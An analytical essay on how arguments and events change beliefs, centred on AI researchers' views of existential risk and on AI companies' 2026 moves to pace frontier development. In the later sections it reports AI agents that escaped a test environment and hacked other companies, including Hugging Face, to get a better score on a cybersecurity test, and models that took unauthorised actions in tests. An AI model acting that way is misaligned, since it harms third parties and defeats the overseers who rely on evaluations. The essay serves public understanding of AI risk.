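Max Planck is often paraphrased as saying that science advances one funeral at a time. Pierre Azoulay, Christian Fons-Rosen and Joshua Graff Zivin tested this in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (2019) by comparing the fields of 452 eminent life scientists who died prematurely with similar fields whose leading figure was still alive. After a scientist died, their collaborators published less in the field, while other researchers published roughly 8% more. The newcomers' papers drew on different earlier work and were unusually likely to become highly cited.

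Outsiders apparently hesitate to challenge a field's leader. The study counted papers and citations but didn't measure beliefs, so collaborators may have published less because they had lost a colleague, without changing their minds. The field changed largely because different people were writing the papers, much as a country's values can change when one generation replaces another. The results also don't show that the dead scientists had been wrong, or that they would have rejected the new ideas.

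For someone trying to change a field, winning over newcomers may be more realistic than converting its most prominent member.

### Persuaders have stakes too

The economist trying to persuade Vera may have built a career on carbon taxes. In an experiment reported in *Persuasion and self-persuasion* (2020), people grew more confident that they had done well on an intelligence test when they learned that they could earn money by convincing others of it. Confidence also made them more persuasive. A campaigner's sincerity is therefore poor evidence that they are right.

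Even experts who are meant to be independent can favour the side they think hired them. *More Than a Feelin'* cites research in which psychologists assessed criminal defendants from the same case facts. Those who believed the prosecution had hired them gave higher risk scores than those who believed the defence had.

A belief can be true even when someone's role or income favours it. Spamann points out that when people randomly assigned to different sides make different predictions, at least one side must be wrong, but the difference doesn't show which, and one side might be perfectly accurate.

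A stake in the answer affects how much weight someone's word deserves. Suppose an engineer at a nuclear reactor would call it safe 95% of the time if it were safe, and 80% of the time if it weren't. Her assurance has a likelihood ratio of 0.95 / 0.80, or about 1.2, so it is very weak evidence of safety, but it isn't evidence of danger. If she says the reactor is unsafe, the ratio in favour of danger is 0.20 / 0.05 = 4. It makes sense to listen especially carefully to people who speak against their own interests, and to judge everyone else's arguments on their merits.

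### What helps

When a question is new, people can study it before they know which answer will suit them. A city council could agree on how to judge a bus scheme before deciding which department would lose money to pay for it. The bargaining experiments support this, but the smaller effect in the replication suggests the benefit would be modest. It is too late for Vera to do this, but she and the economist could each still list the weaknesses in their own case.

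Getting a commitment before the evidence arrives also helps. An official who has said in advance which result would justify a change will find it harder to dismiss that result later. DellaVigna and colleagues recommend considering barriers to adoption while designing a trial. That could mean testing a change to a letter the city already sends, and naming the person who will update it if the trial succeeds.

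Changing the incentive is probably the best option when the stake affects only what people say or do. Small rewards for accuracy are unlikely to be enough, because they leave the original stake in place. Vera might stop opposing the tax if the law guaranteed her another job at similar pay. If the stake had shaped her belief, that belief might change more slowly, since the law students' bias persisted after their role ended. None of these experiments removed a stake someone had held for years, so it is hard to say how long such a change would take.

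## How AI researchers respond to arguments about AI safety

AI researchers typically put the chance that AI will cause human extinction or something similarly bad at about 5%, but few mention this risk when asked what worries them most about AI. Nobody has yet shown whether arguments about safety change researchers' minds, because the tests so far have been too small or have had no control group.

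### Two surveys, two questions

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, describes a survey that the research group AI Impacts ran in October 2023. In it, 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues made predictions about AI. Each researcher saw one of three versions of a question about the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer to each version was 5% or 10%.

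In the summer of 2024, a team at University College London asked AI researchers, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" The team sorted 3,718 written answers into 51 categories (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026, *What are AI researchers worried about?*). The largest were malicious use (10.6%), misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and job losses (7.1%). Only 3.4% of answers were about existential risk.

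These results are compatible because the 5% is a probability and the 3.4% is a share of people. Every researcher in the UCL survey could have thought that AI had a 5% chance of ending humanity and still named misinformation, which was already happening. Answers to an open question also depend on what comes to mind first, whereas AI Impacts asked directly about extinction, which some respondents might not have thought of otherwise.

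The 3.4% for existential risk also depends on how the UCL team drew its categories. The team had separate categories for worries about alignment and control (4.0%), advanced AI (2.0%), unspecified safety problems (1.6%) and human disempowerment (1.0%). Together with existential risk, these add up to 12%, though some answers may have been counted twice and others probably had nothing to do with catastrophe. Four categories about how people use AI came to nearly 25%, so misuse was the bigger worry either way. Karanam, who did most of the sorting, concedes in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that the 3% figure "doesn't tell the full story", partly because a larger group worried about controlling future AI.

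Only 9% of the UCL respondents thought that AI's risks outweighed its benefits, but when asked about policy, four in ten opposed developing AI as quickly as possible, while 29% were in favour (Tech Brew, 2025). *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a newer survey in which more than half of AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced systems. Researchers may have become more worried since 2024, but the survey questions differed, and someone could want to slow AI development because of jobs or misinformation.

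The form of a probability question can greatly change the answers. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Katja Grace, who leads the group's survey, discusses a study that showed people examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of dying from a lightning strike, and then asked them to give the risk of extinction as "1 in X". Their answers were nearly a million times lower than usual. Grace doubts that this explains the 5%, because someone who meant one in a million would more naturally enter 0% or 1%. Researchers who had thought a lot about the subject also gave figures similar to or slightly higher than those of researchers who hadn't.

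### What each team says about the other's survey

O'Donovan and colleagues object that AI Impacts treats researchers as forecasters, leaves no room for other ways of thinking about risk, and has a particular interest in existential risk. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part in the survey because of that focus. If many sceptics did the same, the results overstate researchers' concern.

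Grace replies that the invitation described the topic only as the future of AI progress, and that 95% of people who answered any question reached the end. The best evidence for Grace's view is that respondents who had given little or very little thought to the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines also gave a median of 5%, so committed safety advocates can't explain that figure. Sceptics could still have stayed away, as Dietterich did. Grace thinks too few stayed away to matter, but the evidence is thin. In 2024, only 12 people explained why they hadn't responded, and two of them objected to the likely consequences of such research.

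Grace in turn criticises the UCL survey's response rate of 4%, compared with 15% for AI Impacts. The comparison is a little unfair because the 4% includes only the 4,260 responses UCL analysed, while the 15% includes everyone who answered anything. About 7.6% of the people UCL invited started its survey. The AI Impacts rate was still twice as high, probably partly because AI Impacts paid participants around $50 and UCL paid nothing. Neither rate is high enough to rule out a substantial bias.

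They also disagree about whether asking for probabilities makes sense. Grace accepts that researchers' forecasts are inconsistent and unreliable, and that many respondents may not have had literal extinction in mind. But the forecasts refute the claim that nobody who works in AI is worried. That seems right, and it's compatible with the UCL finding that most researchers worry more about other things.

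Both surveys may not reflect the views of people at the leading AI companies. In the UCL survey, 77% of respondents worked in universities or research organisations. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) is based on interviews with 25 leading researchers, held in August and September 2025. Twenty of them named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks. Those at frontier companies regularly discussed AI improving itself, while the academics were more sceptical. Karanam found similar levels of concern about existential risk in universities and industry, but "industry" covers far more than the few companies building the most advanced models.

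### Tools or agents?

In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) looked for the beliefs behind these disagreements. Field emailed 1,090 people, mostly authors at the machine learning conference NeurIPS, and 111 took part. About two-thirds were academics and a sixth worked in industry. Many were unfamiliar with basic terms in AI safety.

| Term | What it means | Had never heard of it, or only heard of it | Knew it well or fairly well |
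|---|---|---|---|
| AI alignment problem | How to make AI reliably pursue human values and interests | 33% | 47% |
| Scalable oversight | Ways to supervise AI as it becomes more capable than people | 58% | 23% |
| Instrumental convergence | The tendency of agents with very different goals to seek some of the same things, such as self-preservation | 63% | 21% |
| Coherent extrapolated volition | Yudkowsky's proposal to act on what people would want if they knew more | 77% | 8% |

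Field's abstract describes the 21% as everyone who had heard of instrumental convergence, which overstates the gap. Specialist terms are also a hard test of what researchers know, since 43% in the same survey barely knew "empirical risk minimization", a standard idea in machine learning. People can also hold an idea without knowing its name, since 51% agreed that drives for self-preservation and control would emerge in sufficiently advanced AI.

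Respondents' views fell into two clusters. Some saw AI as a controllable tool and tended to think that future systems would have no goals of their own, that people could always turn them off, and that the risk of catastrophe is overstated. Others saw advanced AI as an agent that might resist control, and usually wanted to build it more slowly. But the clusters overlap. While 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated, so at least a fifth of respondents agreed with both.

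People in the "tool" cluster knew less about AI safety, and Field suggests that unfamiliarity may explain some of their scepticism. For example, 15% of people who knew about scalable oversight thought we could always just turn AI off, compared with 41% of the rest. But people who are already worried have more reason to read about safety, so the worry may have come first. The sample also included about eight safety researchers, most of whom Field recruited through a safety fellowship, and they may account for part of the gap. If all eight were among the roughly 25 people who knew about scalable oversight, and none of them thought we could always turn AI off, agreement among the other 17 would be about 24%, which is closer to 41%.

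Other correlations were weak. Familiarity with instrumental convergence correlated at −0.23 with the belief that people overstate catastrophic risks. Even if differences in familiarity caused differences in that belief, they would account for only about 5% of its variation (the square of −0.23).

### What happened when researchers read the arguments

Field then randomly assigned each person one of four readings and compared their agreement with nine statements before and after:

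- an excerpt by Stuart Russell, a leading AI researcher, on why alignment is difficult
- Bill Joy's warning about the dangers of several new technologies
- a vivid account by Leopold Aschenbrenner of how AI might develop in the near future
- a *WIRED* article about AI misuse that didn't mention extinction, as a baseline

Participants found Russell's excerpt the most convincing. Some objected to extrapolating from trends on a graph, or to what one called "the usual dramatic narrativization of events". Participants' views moved slightly towards concern, but the changes could have been due to chance. The different readings had similar effects.

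Field suggests that people may be defensive about their worldviews, but the experiment was too small to support that. Only 87 people reached the final part, or about 22 per reading. Comparing two groups of that size gives an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if it is at least about 0.8 standard deviations. Adjusting for people's earlier answers might lower this to 0.6, but Coppock's articles typically had an effect of 0.1. Even if researchers responded as most people do to an article, Field would probably not have detected the effect. Field also didn't follow up with participants later.

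### Liking a text and changing one's mind

An earlier study is a common source of advice on what to give researchers to read. In 2022, Vael Gates and Collin Burns asked roughly 28 randomly selected researchers who had published at machine learning conferences to read or watch eight introductions to AI safety. The researchers rated how much they liked each one, how much they agreed with it and how informative it was.

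The AI researchers preferred technical material written by machine learning researchers. Their favourite was the opening of *More Is Different for AI*, a series by the researcher Jacob Steinhardt, and their least favourite was a talk by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith on AI that seeks power. In written comments, they asked for empirical evidence and complained about philosophy, speculation and appeals to fear. Steinhardt's series distinguishes between an "engineering" approach, which starts from problems in existing systems, and a "philosophy" approach, which involves reasoning about very advanced ones.

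Gates and Burns didn't ask whether any of the material had changed the researchers' views. Readers pointed out that the highest-rated text barely mentions alignment and makes no explicit claim about extinction, while the two lowest-rated pieces were among the most direct about extinction. So the ratings may mainly show that researchers like articles about AI safety that leave out the part they disagree with. One reader guessed that a typical researcher would enjoy Steinhardt's posts and carry on as before, but would come away from a talk by Gates at least knowing that alignment is a field of research.

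A gentler text could still help by getting people to think about a subject they would otherwise dismiss, but the study can't show whether it does. Everyone also went through the material in the same order and could see who had written it, so the order and the writers' reputations may have affected the ratings. An unpopular text might even change more minds than a popular one. In other research, people have been influenced by studies they rated as poor, and have liked a good listener without being any more persuaded.

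Gates also interviewed around 100 AI researchers, presenting the standard arguments for existential risk and asking what they thought. Field used 42 of the transcripts to choose the nine statements in the later survey, including "AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means AI that is better at scientific research than the best humans. Interviews like these are a good way to learn what researchers object to, but without a comparison group they can't show how much the arguments changed anyone's views.

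### A talk at Harvard

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) tested a direct argument that AI could cause human extinction, though on a general audience. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gave a 13-minute talk based on the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Greg Kestin then questioned him for about 35 minutes, raising counterarguments, before the audience asked questions. In anonymous surveys before and after the event, 89 of the roughly 180 people there estimated the probability that AI would cause extinction or permanent disempowerment if companies developed it largely unimpeded.

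| Familiarity with the arguments | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

The average estimate across everyone rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Newcomers' estimates moved most, as one would expect if they were hearing the arguments for the first time. None of the ten experts raised their estimates, which is suggestive but weak evidence that experts are less likely to do so. If they were as likely to as the next most familiar group, there would still be an 8% chance of this result. They also described themselves as experts only after the talk, which could have changed how much they thought they had known before it.

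There was no control group, and the audience could easily guess which answer Soares hoped for. The audience had also chosen to attend a talk about a book with that title, and already put the risk at 50%, while researchers in the AI Impacts survey gave an average answer of 16.2% to a similar question. Their responses therefore aren't a good guide to how a sceptical engineer would respond.

### A trial that could answer the question

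None of these studies randomly assigned people who build AI to hear an argument or join a control group, then checked their views weeks later. A trial could do this by showing one group the strongest available case that advanced AI could be catastrophic and having the other spend the same time on an unrelated technical subject. The case would include a demonstration of a current system misbehaving, since researchers ask for evidence.

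Suppose the organisers want to detect an effect of 0.2 standard deviations, about twice that of a typical article. On Field's question about whether people overstate catastrophic risks, that would be 0.24 points on a five-point scale. The number of people needed in each group is:

$$n = \frac{2\,(1.96 + 0.84)^2}{0.2^2} = 392$$

The 1.96 limits the chance of a false positive to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real effect of that size. Asking everyone the same questions beforehand reduces the number of people needed. If people's earlier and later answers have a correlation of 0.7, the organisers can multiply that number by 1 − 0.7², which gives 200 per group. To allow for a quarter of participants dropping out before the follow-up, the organisers should recruit 267 per group, or 534 in total.

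A trial of 534 people would be enough only if the effect didn't fade. If the effect had halved to 0.1 by the follow-up, the trial would need four times as many people, or about 2,140. Recruiting that many published researchers is realistic, because AI Impacts got 2,778 responses from around 20,000 invitations. Recruiting that many people from frontier companies would be much harder, since even *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a prominent statement by employees of those companies, has 1,171 signatories. A trial there might be limited to 534 people and so could miss a smaller lasting effect.

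If colleagues are likely to share the material, the organisers should assign whole teams rather than individuals to each group, which would require more participants. The follow-up should be a separate survey with no visible link to the material. In it, the organisers could ask participants how likely they think a catastrophe is and what they think of specific safety policies, then offer them a paid day to work on a safety problem and record who accepts.

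A third group should see the best case *against* worrying about catastrophe. If researchers moved equally far towards whichever case they saw, that would show that a good presentation can persuade them, but it would be poor evidence that either case was right.

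## From changed views to changed conduct in AI companies

In 2026, many people who build advanced AI said publicly that the world might need to slow its development, and their companies took some costly steps in that direction, though small ones compared with what the most worried employees wanted. Nobody has shown how much of the change came from argument. People who agree that a race is dangerous can still keep racing if each expects the others to.

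### What the July letter asked for

On 28 July, employees of leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*. The chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta signed it, as did Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and more than 1,100 others. They asked the US government to "support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools needed to deliberately ...". Automated AI development means AI doing the research that produces better AI.

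So the signatories asked for a way to slow AI development, but didn't ask anyone to use it yet. Some headlines missed this, including ABC7's *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026). *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026) was more accurate. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, quotes Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signatories: "they don't want a pause".

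The letter is vague on purpose. Mowshowitz explains in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that people could sign it without agreeing on how great the danger is or whether it is time to act. Nate Soares complained that the phrase "emerging risks" could mean either today's models breaking out of test environments or future machines replacing humanity.

Signatories' comments show that people with very different views signed the same text. Micah Carroll of OpenAI thinks the world may soon want a coordinated slowdown or even an indefinite ban. Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic doesn't think the current pace is dangerous yet. Danny Sawyer of Google warns that pacing AI could do more harm than good, but would rather someone planned it carefully than improvised it in a crisis. As with the statements that AI mediators draft, agreeing on a text doesn't show that people's views have converged.

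OpenAI and Anthropic also endorsed the letter, so their employees weren't defying them by signing it. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that OpenAI helped shape the letter's language, according to its chief executive, Sam Altman. Mowshowitz quotes a count from the evening of 28 July, which used LinkedIn to estimate staff numbers and found that 9.8% of Anthropic's employees had signed, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's. People who didn't sign may have disagreed, been nervous or not heard about it.

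### The reasons signatories gave

A copy of *Pacing the Frontier* from the day of publication includes 70 comments. Some make arguments that would have applied equally well years earlier. Elizabeth Edwards-Appell of Anthropic writes that the industry is trying to build things smarter than humans, and that nobody knows how to make sure they stay under human control. Xerxes Dotiwalla of Google points out that researchers can test whether an AI behaves well, but not whether it will keep doing so when it matters.

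Others cite what AI can now do. Alex Cloud of Anthropic was writing code by hand a year earlier, but now gives instructions to Claude, the company's AI, which runs the experiments. Max Kaufmann, also of Anthropic, says progress is much faster than seemed likely even a year ago. Stephanie Chan of Google reports being surprised by the speed of progress every few months, despite repeatedly revising expectations. Someone who keeps underestimating the speed of progress should probably already be forecasting faster progress.

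A few signed because of how they expected the letter to affect other people's views. John Schulman, an OpenAI cofounder who now works at Thinking Machines, hoped it would create common knowledge that companies might need to coordinate. Jeff Klingner of Google thinks coordination will become possible once people at rival companies, in both the United States and China, see that the others want to slow down too. Someone could have these reasons for speaking publicly without having changed their mind about the danger.

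On 21 July, OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped a test environment and hacked into at least two other companies, including the AI company Hugging Face, to get a better score on a cybersecurity test. The incident had dominated the news, but only one comment mentions it, in which Walker Smith of Meta called it an undeniable warning sign.

The incident may still have had considerable influence. Only about 6% of signatories had commented, some may have signed before they heard about the breach, and OpenAI's staff had an obvious reason not to mention it. One OpenAI signatory wrote elsewhere that recent events showed alignment needed more resources than people had thought. People are also unreliable judges of what changed their minds, so the comments are better evidence of which reasons signatories find respectable than of what persuaded them.

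### A resignation and a sceptic's reply

Jacob Coxon signed the letter in July and resigned from Anthropic on 7 September. He had spent three years researching how to train AI models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. According to Nolan (2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*), Coxon wrote that OpenAI's staff had not taken the stakes to heart. He said Anthropic's staff understood them but were racing to get there first because they believed no rival would be as responsible.

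Two colleagues who stayed at Anthropic publicly agreed with parts of this. Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment science team, put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10% and said the company did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks, another team leader, wrote that the most senior employees were the most concerned. Coxon and Hubinger may therefore have had similar beliefs about the danger but reached opposite conclusions about where to work.

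In *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire*, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert (2026) accepts that Coxon was sincere and that a substantial group at the leading companies shares his views. But Lambert thinks that talk of extinction is poorly grounded and that many employees, especially at Anthropic, are out of touch. He thinks working among people who treat AI with "a religious energy" distorts these employees' judgment.

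Lambert takes some disasters seriously, such as AI-assisted attacks on infrastructure. The dispute is mostly about what happens when AI improves itself. Lambert argues that people will still have to allocate resources and make decisions, and that AI will remain weak at intuition and creativity even while it excels at mathematics and programming. AI would then bring real gains to research but no runaway acceleration.

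That is a substantive reason for doubt, but the claim about distorted judgment is harder to assess because Lambert bases it on personal encounters and the impressions of friends outside these companies. Still, it fits what happens in other like-minded groups. An anonymous Anthropic employee commented on the July letter that insiders were debating whether AI would advance itself beyond human control in two years or in four. If those were the only options anyone discussed, a newcomer could easily conclude that four years was the sceptical position.

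Insiders may also know more. Lambert admits that many of them predicted AI's progress correctly when others didn't, but doubts that this makes them right about what comes next. A fair test would score insiders and equally expert outsiders on the same forecasts, including how much human work AI research will still need. The results would be weaker evidence about extinction, as the forecasting tournament's short-run results were.

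### What the companies did

Both OpenAI and Anthropic paused some training after their models took unauthorised actions in tests. But a company can pause some training while still racing to build more powerful models. On 28 August, before Coxon resigned, OpenAI began training a model significantly more powerful than any it had released.

On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes the reasons, which were to improve alignment and better protect the model against theft. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that no specific incident prompted the delay. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that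 the company also paused the general release of new advanced models.

Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, reports that in the AI Futures Project's model, the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, which the project's forecasters think is a slight underestimate.

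Both assessments could be right. Anthropic continued its research during the delay and can use whatever it learned when training starts. Rivals also kept working. The six-week delay could therefore erase a good part of Anthropic's lead while barely changing when the world first faces a dangerous model.

Another of Anthropic's measures may matter more. As an experiment, the company will wait 14 days before using a new model to improve future ones. If the wait applied throughout a period of rapid AI progress, the forecasters estimate that it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and that of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. A wait of 60 to 90 days, which Amodei proposes to require by law, would delay the first by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months. These estimates are very uncertain, and Lifland and colleagues favour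 a much longer pause.

Success also depends on what a company does during a delay, not only on how long the delay lasts. Six weeks of security work could keep the model from being stolen, even if the model arrives almost as soon as it would have otherwise. To judge the effect, outsiders would need to know what changed in those weeks. They would also need the original schedule, since large projects often run late for ordinary reasons.

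### Why people who agree may still race

Axios calls the companies' position a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose two evenly matched companies can each slow down or race. If both make the same choice, each gains 50 commercially. If only one races, it gains 80 and the other gains 20. Each would lose 500 in a catastrophe. They agree that the probability of a catastrophe is 10% if both race, 9% if one does and 4% if neither does.

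Each company's payoff is its commercial gain minus the expected loss from catastrophe. If both race, for example, each gets 50 − 0.10 × 500 = 0.

| | B slows down | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A slows down** | A gets 30, B gets 30 | A gets −25, B gets 35 |
| **A races** | A gets 35, B gets −25 | A gets 0, B gets 0 |

A and B each do better by racing, whatever the other does. So both race and get 0, even though they agree completely about the risk and would both prefer to slow down together and get 30.

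Now suppose that a persuasive report convinces both companies that all three probabilities are twice as high.

| | B slows down | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A slows down** | A gets 10, B gets 10 | A gets −70, B gets −10 |
| **A races** | A gets −10, B gets −70 | A gets −50, B gets −50 |

A now does better by slowing down if B does, but still does better by racing if B races. The report has therefore made A willing to slow down as part of an agreement, but A may still race without one. If the three probabilities kept rising in proportion, A would slow down whatever B did only once the chance of catastrophe with both racing passed 60%. Between 12% and 60%, A's choice depends on what it expects B to do.

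In that range, evidence about B may be more useful than another argument about the danger, which is a good reason to take Schulman's and Klingner's comments seriously. A public letter can show each company that people at the others also want to slow down, though it can't show that their employers will do so.

The numbers in the tables are invented. Real companies can watch one another and respond over time, which makes cooperation easier, though having more than two competitors makes it harder. Restraint can also bring commercial benefits that the tables leave out. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's responsible practices had attracted them. He says the other companies almost always became more interested in those practices afterwards, and he calls this a "Race to the Top".

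Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Anthropic is also racing to build superintelligence, which pushes rivals to go faster. Recruits may also praise a practice because they think Anthropic wants to hear it. Amodei acknowledges that being ahead speeds up the field, but believes Anthropic's record justifies the strategy. Constantin (2026), in *I take responsibility*, reports that Amodei has cited holding back the Mythos model for four months and turning away firms under Chinese control as examples of the company's restraint.

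### Agreeing on a limit

On the day Amodei announced the delay, OpenAI leaders Altman and Greg Brockman suggested that companies agree on limits to how capable AI may become, with safeguards in place before each increase (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). Such a deal needs a measure of capability that every company accepts. OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki has proposed perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, with lower scores meaning better predictions (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI chief scientist thinks ‘perplexity’ might be the key*).

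Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disputed the measure on 4 December. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) gives two of his objections. The first is that each company measures perplexity on its own private code, so the scores aren't comparable. The second is that the measure covers only pretraining, when a model learns to predict text, so companies could stay under the limit and put more effort into reinforcement learning, a later stage that rewards models for high-scoring outputs.

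Kaplan's figures support the second objection. Two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o1, had nearly the same loss (the logarithm of perplexity), at about 0.904, so a limit based only on perplexity would have treated them the same. But o1 had improved so much after pretraining that it scored 142.5 on Anthropic's internal capability index, compared with 127 for GPT-4o.

Pachocki and Kaplan had both signed the July letter. They disagree less about whether to have limits than about how to tell when a company has reached one. Researchers could make progress on this by checking which measures best predict dangerous abilities. Each company has an interest in a measure that suits its own methods, which is a good reason to have outsiders do the checking.

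Competition law is another obstacle, because it can forbid rivals from agreeing to hold back their products. Geoff Penington of OpenAI and Stephanie Chan of Google, who both signed the letter, named it as one thing that makes coordination difficult. This gives companies one reason to want government involvement, which the letter asked for.

Investors may also make slowing down harder. Anthropic raised $81 billion when it listed on the stock market on 19 November, the largest such offering on record, and OpenAI has been preparing its own. Shareholders who bought in expecting rapid growth could object to a long pause. But Anthropic announced its delay 11 days after listing, so investor pressure evidently didn't rule out a short one. Investors might respond differently to a year without a new model.

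### Accepting the risk and staying

The journalist Jasmine Sun has held long, off-the-record interviews with researchers at leading AI companies. She told the podcast host Zershaaneh Qureshi that almost all of them said they had no idea what to advise an ordinary 17-year-old, because they expected so many jobs to disappear. Some even thought their technology might kill everyone, but they kept building it.

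Their reasons varied. Some were optimistic about what AI would do for humanity, and some thought AI would arrive whatever they did. Others wanted to secure their own future before AI left everyone else in a "permanent underclass". Sun didn't use a random sample, so the interviews show which motives exist but not how common each is.

Staying at an AI company can be consistent with believing that AI is dangerous. Suppose a researcher thinks the probability of catastrophe is 10% if a cautious company leads and 12% if a careless one does. Helping the cautious company would then make sense, provided the researcher's work helps it lead without making everyone go faster. This is also a convenient belief for someone with a well-paid job there. To test it, the researcher could write down in advance what would make them leave. Amodei says Anthropic would stop if it concluded that AI couldn't be built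 safely. That promise would mean more if the company described what evidence would persuade it.

Sun also met a few influential people who didn't mind whether humans stayed in control, and one who thought AI systems deserved the future more than humans did. She doesn't think these views are common in the companies. But more evidence that AI might take control wouldn't worry people who hold them, because they don't think that would be bad.

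Social status may also discourage caution. Sun says that "doomer" has become an insult in Silicon Valley, which could steer young researchers away from safety. Technical safety work seems less affected, partly because pioneers such as Geoffrey Hinton have warned about the dangers of AI. A researcher who would be embarrassed to call for a slowdown might still be happy to take a safety job.

### Four explanations, and how to tell them apart

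Arguments about AI safety circulated for years before 2026 and may explain the change, but there are at least three other explanations. The table gives a pattern that would support each one.

| Explanation | What one would expect to find |
|---|---|
| Earlier argument prepared people | After the July breach, people who already knew the arguments became more worried than similar colleagues who didn't |
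| Events moved them | The same people's private forecasts changed soon after events, whether or not they knew the arguments |
| Worried people joined these companies | New employees were already worried when they accepted the job, and changed little afterwards |
| Public statements serve the companies | Private forecasts are calmer than public ones, and companies resist rules that would really constrain them |

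Events clearly mattered to some people. Altman called the Hugging Face breach the first he had experienced "viscerally", and said that it forced OpenAI to pause training. But the breach can't explain everything, because Anthropic had called for a globally coordinated way to pause on 4 June, almost seven weeks before OpenAI disclosed the breach. Steady gains in capability are a better candidate explanation, since they came before both the breach and Anthropic's call.

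Argument and events may also have had a combined effect. Mowshowitz, in *The Pacing of the Frontier*, writes that many people became far more alarmed after the summer's incidents, as they should "given what they previously believed about the difficulty of alignment". The breach looked like the start of something worse to someone who expected capable AI to evade control, while someone without that belief could have seen a security bug. If so, years of argument that seemed to change nobody's mind may have determined how people interpreted the evidence when it came.

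Selection probably explains some of the difference between companies. Amodei says that many people joined Anthropic because of its responsible practices, and its employees were three times as likely as OpenAI's to sign the letter. Anthropic's chief executive had also signed it, so employees may have felt freer to sign or more pressure to do so. The signature count doesn't show how much each of these factors mattered.

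The companies' interests could explain why they endorsed a letter that required nothing of them immediately. Warnings about powerful AI can also advertise a powerful product. Those interests don't explain Coxon's resignation, and it is hard to see how Hubinger's admission that Anthropic had no plan would have helped the company sell shares. Nearly a quarter of the first 1,134 signatories were anonymous, so those people weren't seeking personal publicity, although their signatures still added to the total.

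The best evidence would come from asking the same employees for private, dated forecasts every few months, starting before they join. The outside evaluators Anthropic has begun to embed could collect these forecasts without showing them to managers. The first survey should ask which arguments people already know, and later ones should ask what they have read and which incidents they have heard about. Showing that the arguments caused any change would still require a randomised trial of them, because people choose what to read.

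To learn about conduct, the evaluators could also record each company's planned training dates and safety spending, then compare these plans with what the company does. They should keep surveying people who leave, in case the most worried employees are the ones who resign.
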